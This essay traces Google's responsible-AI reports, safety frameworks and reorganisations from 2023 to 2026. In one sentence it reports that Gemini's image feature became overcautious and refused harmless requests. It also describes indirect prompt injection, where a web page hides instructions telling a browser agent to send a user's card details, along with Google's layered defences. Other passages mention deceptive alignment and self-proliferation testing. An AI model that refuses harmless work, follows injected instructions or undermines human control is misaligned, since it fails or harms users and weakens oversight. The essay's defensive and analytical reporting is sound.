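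Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available, and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". An AI governance expert called the safety information in the six-page card "meager". According to PauseAI, Google added on 28 April that outside testers had examined the model, but did not name them.

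The White House text sets no deadline for reports, so Google can argue that a late one still counts. Calling the model "experimental", as Google had also called Bard, is a weaker defence, because the promise covered significant public releases. Anyone could use the model, and Google advertised it as its most capable yet. The card's contents are harder to defend than its timing, because Google had promised that its reports would include dangerous capability evaluations, as far as it could responsibly disclose them, and it postponed those.

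In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks during development, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. However, Google has confirmed that it gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to open the model to the public.

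## From the 2023 report to its successors, 2024 to 2026

Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team in the same month it published the 2023 report. Dave (2024), in Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, reported that the team's leader, Jen Gennai, had suddenly left her post and that Google had divided her staff of about 30 in two. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said 90 percent had moved to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services. The other 10 percent, about three people, stayed where they were.

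Gabriel said the change would "strengthen and scale" responsible innovation at Google, because trust and safety was already part of the company's product reviews. He declined to say how AI Principles reviews would work from then on, and some of Wired's four sources said nobody had told them.

A larger department could give reviewers more influence over more products. But the old team had sometimes blocked projects, including image generators and voice synthesis algorithms that could produce deepfakes, and Google did not say who could block projects now. The team had already lost its influence over the most advanced models, as Google DeepMind's own Responsibility and Safety Council handled the ethics reviews for Gemini.

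Dave also wrote that every project had to undergo a privacy review, but most teams did not have to seek AI Principles guidance. This supports what two employees had told Bloomberg about voluntary reviews.

### The suspension of Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to the Gemini app, the chatbot formerly called Bard. It could draw people, which Google had considered too risky for Imagen in 2022. Within three weeks its historically inaccurate pictures had spread widely online. They showed people of various ethnicities and often played down or left out white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong' following widely panned image generator*. On 22 February Google suspended the generation of all images of people.

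Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that engineers had adjusted the feature to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. They had failed to allow for requests where a range is plainly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical period. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned.

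In its 2022 tests, Google had found the opposite fault in Imagen, which tended to draw people with lighter skin. The correction for that kind of bias went too far. According to the 2023 report, Google tested its products with innocent prompts as well as malicious ones, so an ordinary request for a historical picture was within scope. Raghavan did not say whether testers had missed the problem or had found it and been overruled.

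The feature came out only weeks after Google split up the Responsible Innovation team, but neither account connects the two events. Google had probably reviewed the feature before the split.

In the same month, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) published a critique of the AI Principles and the board's oversight of them. The group argued that Google had not successfully put the principles into practice. Part of its evidence was a New York Times report that Google was developing generative AI for at least 21 personal and professional tasks, including life advice.

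### The May 2024 paper

In April 2024 Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to where the company builds its models. *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), a 23-page paper Google published in May, describes the change and mentions that other responsibility teams had recently joined trust and safety. Google wrote that these moves created "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". The paper has no chart of who approves what, so readers can't check that claim from the paper alone.

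The paper presents an "AI Responsibility Lifecycle" with four phases:

1. **Research** covers studies of possible harms and how to test for them.
2. **Design** covers content policies, security and the safeguards around a model. Some safeguards check what the user types and others check what the model produces.
3. **Govern** covers risk assessment, adversarial testing and monitoring after launch.
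4. **Share** covers model cards, technical reports and work with governments and other companies.

Its most useful distinction is between a model and a product. Reviewers first assess the benefits and harms of a model's possible uses, then assess each product built on it separately, because the same model can carry different risks in a tool for artists and in one that predicts natural disasters. The image failure would have made a good example, because the fault came from adjustments Google made for the image feature, and Raghavan had stressed that the Gemini app was separate from its underlying models.

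Google promised lessons from the first half of 2024, but neither the paper nor the annual report that followed in February 2025 mentions the suspension of image generation.

The paper shows progress on extreme risks. In the 2023 report, Google had said only that dangerous capability evaluations were "likely to inform" its decisions. By May, it wrote that it was using the research to inform them.

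### How the 2025 report differs

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) is the sixth in the annual series and covers 2024. It differs from the previous report in almost every way.

| | Report on 2023 | Report on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 49 pages | 17 pages |
| Organisation | Product chapter follows the seven principles | Four functions from a US government standard |
| Main counts | Over 500 AI Principles reviews | Over 150 red-team exercises; over 300 research papers |
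| Launch decisions | Reviewers approve projects, with oversight by senior management | Executive reviewers decide |
| Case studies | Lookout, AI in Search, Bard | Model cards, AlphaFold 3, Gemma, NotebookLM, SynthID |
| System card | Eight pages on Bard | None |
| Frontier risk | One paragraph on extreme risks and a short passage on cyber and biological risks | Frontier Safety Framework and tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro |

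The Bard system card and a reprint of the AI Principles account for 11 of the 32 pages that disappeared. Most of the others described individual products and research projects.

The new structure comes from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. "Govern" covers rules and decisions, "map" means identifying risks, "measure" means testing for them, and "manage" means reducing them. This makes it easier to compare Google with other companies that use the framework. But Google no longer has to write something under each of its promises, as the old layout required. Unfair bias had its own heading in both the research and product chapters of the 2023 report, but in the 2025 report it gets little more than a sentence on policy and a mention of two academic tests.

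The change in what Google counted matters more, because a review ends in a judgement about a particular project, whereas a red-team exercise or a research paper may not affect a launch. The figure of 300 papers is also a poor measure of 2024's output, because Google had given the same figure in May for everything its researchers had published on the subject since 2012. The Content Adversarial Red Team ran the 150 exercises, but Google did not say what period they covered or how many faults they found.

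Google's 2025 report was clearer than its 2023 report about who makes launch decisions. The 2023 report mentioned "senior-management oversight" without saying who made the final decision. The 2025 report said that executives with expertise in responsible AI examine test results, safeguards and risks before making "a launch decision", which resembles Gennai's account of the decision on Bard. Google did not say who the executives were or whether any were independent of the business that wanted the launch.

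The kind of case study changed too. One in the 2023 report covers Lookout, an app that describes pictures to people who are blind or have low vision. Its developers had to decide whether the app should state the gender of a person in a photograph, which is useful to know but easy to get wrong. After consulting blind, trans and non-binary people, they left gender out of the captions and let the app offer a best guess only if the user asked. Google admitted that the app would still make mistakes, and that its users had to request details that sighted people get without effort.

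None of the 2025 cases shows a conflict between two principles as plainly. The closest is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. It could help drug researchers, but also people trying to make biological weapons. Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts, compared the model with existing tools, and sent the assessment to a council of senior specialists. Google did not report what the experts disagreed about or what changed as a result.

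For Gemma, a family of models that outsiders can download and modify, Google wrote that test results were "within acceptable thresholds", without giving the results or the thresholds. It had used similar wording for Bard. But the 2025 report includes more outside checks. A Gemma model did well on AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by a non-profit consortium that Google helped to found, and an outside firm rated Google Cloud's AI risk management "mature". The Gemini app, Google Cloud and Workspace were certified under an international standard for AI management. The management rating and certifications show that procedures exist, but not how the products behave.

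Google piloted a system card for Bard but did not repeat it, relying instead on technical reports and model cards, which it said it published "regularly". Within two months, the lateness of its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro cast doubt on that claim.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

The largest addition to the 2025 report is the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2024. Google describes it in only a short paragraph and leaves the details to separate documents.

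The framework depends on "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards. Google DeepMind tests its models for signs that they are approaching these thresholds. If a model is approaching one, the laboratory considers security measures to make the model's weights (the numbers that contain what it has learned) harder to steal. It also considers deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, to make the model harder for users to misuse.

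Suppose a model reaches a cybersecurity threshold when it enables one unskilled person to carry out an attack that used to need a team of experts. A filter on Google's service could block requests for such attacks, but a thief could avoid the filter by running a stolen copy of the model on another computer. A model near that threshold would therefore need strong security even if Google never released it.

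Google revised the framework in February 2025 and announced the changes in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*, a blog post that accompanied the annual report. The revision recommends where Google should make the greatest effort to prevent theft and sets out a procedure for choosing deployment measures. It also covers deceptive alignment, the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. Google said it had applied the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0.

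The 2025 annual report uses an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as its example. Google tested the model before launch for self-proliferation (the ability to spread copies of itself), offensive hacking, persuasion and child safety harms. This description is more specific than anything in the main text of the 2023 report. But the 2025 report gives no results from these tests, so readers cannot tell from it how close the model came to any threshold.

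### The rewritten AI Principles

Google rewrote the AI Principles when it published the 2025 report. Three broad commitments replaced the seven objectives: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment", and "collaborative progress, together". Google also removed the list of four excluded areas. It had warned below the old list that it "may evolve", but neither the blog post nor the report mentions the removal.

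In the blog post, Google gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, AI had grown from a specialised research subject into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Second, governments and international bodies, including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had published frameworks that companies could use as a common baseline. Third, Google argued that democracies should lead the global competition in AI, and that companies and governments that share their values should build AI that "supports national security".

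The new text keeps parts of the old exclusions. Google still promises to weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It lists human oversight, due diligence and feedback among the means of doing so. It will also consider whether a project needs custom work or uses technology already widely available, a factor that also appeared in the 2018 principles. Google did not replace the bans on weapons and on surveillance that breaches international norms.

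The main objection is that Google replaced two limits with its own judgement. Under the old text, an employee could argue that a project broke Google's promise not to build weapons. Now the employee has to show that the project's risks are too great for its benefits, and national security openly counts as a benefit. The old terms were vague, as critics complained in 2018, but Google could have defined them more precisely.

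The argument from common standards is also incomplete, because frameworks such as NIST's describe how an organisation should find and manage risks but don't settle whether a company should make weapons, which the 2018 exclusions did. Google's argument about democracies does address that question. Someone who thinks democratic governments need advanced AI for their defence could reasonably regard a blanket ban as irresponsible. But that argument supports working with such governments, which Google could have done while keeping some limits on the work.

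In April 2026 Google made a deal with the Pentagon that lets the military use its technology. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees have publicly said they resigned over it. The deal would not necessarily have broken the 2018 rules, which allowed some military work. But employees who objected in 2026 could no longer cite the published ban on weapons that staff had won by objecting to Project Maven.

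### The 2026 report and later changes

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, covers 2025 in 16 pages. It does not count AI Principles reviews, and Google again did not report how many projects it had refused or sent back. The main count is of red-team exercises, of which the Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 in 2025 alone. That is over twice the total in the previous report, if the earlier total was only slightly above the stated 150. Google did not say what the exercises found.

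Google gave more detail on who approves a launch. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, while central risk reviewers and several specialised forums handle the products built on them. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, advises on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The council gives directors a formal role in overseeing AI, but only as advisers on long-term questions.

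Much of the new material concerns agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. Agents create a risk that Bard's first version largely avoided: indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the agent reads. For example, if someone asks the agent in Google's Chrome browser to buy a train ticket, a page it visits could contain hidden instructions to send the user's card details elsewhere.

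Google described several defences. A classifier checks each page for such instructions. Limits on which sites the agent can use keep it to data relevant to the task. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and vetoes those that don't fit what the user wanted. The user must also confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. Each layer could catch an attack that another missed, but the report gives no figures for how often attacks still succeed. Google also built a sandbox, a closed imitation of the internet, to test agents without exposing the public web to them.

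The 2026 report is more informative about frontier risk than its predecessors. The framework now has a threshold for harmful manipulation, defined as a model's ability to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that could cause severe harm. When Google launched Gemini 3, it published a separate report on how it had tested the model against the thresholds and why it considered the model safe to release. Google named outside testers, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had published the safety documents and given the institute access only after the release.

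Four of the 16 pages are about benefits such as flood forecasts, genetics and screening for blindness. Laurie Richardson, who oversees trust and safety at Google, and Helen King, who oversees responsibility at Google DeepMind, defended this emphasis in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026). They wrote that responsibility also means giving people broad access to AI's benefits. Google had always weighed benefits in its reviews, and the 2023 report showed it weighing some of them against risks in particular decisions. The pages on floods and genetics instead mostly describe achievements.

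In August 2026 Google was reorganising its reviewers again, moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that had housed the Responsible Innovation team. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported concern that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Google had justified moving teams into DeepMind in 2024 by the value of being close to the models, and by that reasoning the new move has a drawback.

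Google changed the framework again in September, raising the security level to "2+" for three types of dangerous capability (Rijo, 2026). It also added tiers that it will track below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These tiers could give Google earlier warning than a single threshold would.

On 30 September Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and limit who could use it (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The annual reports have lacked this kind of named, specific restriction since the report on 2023. Two weeks after the announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security.
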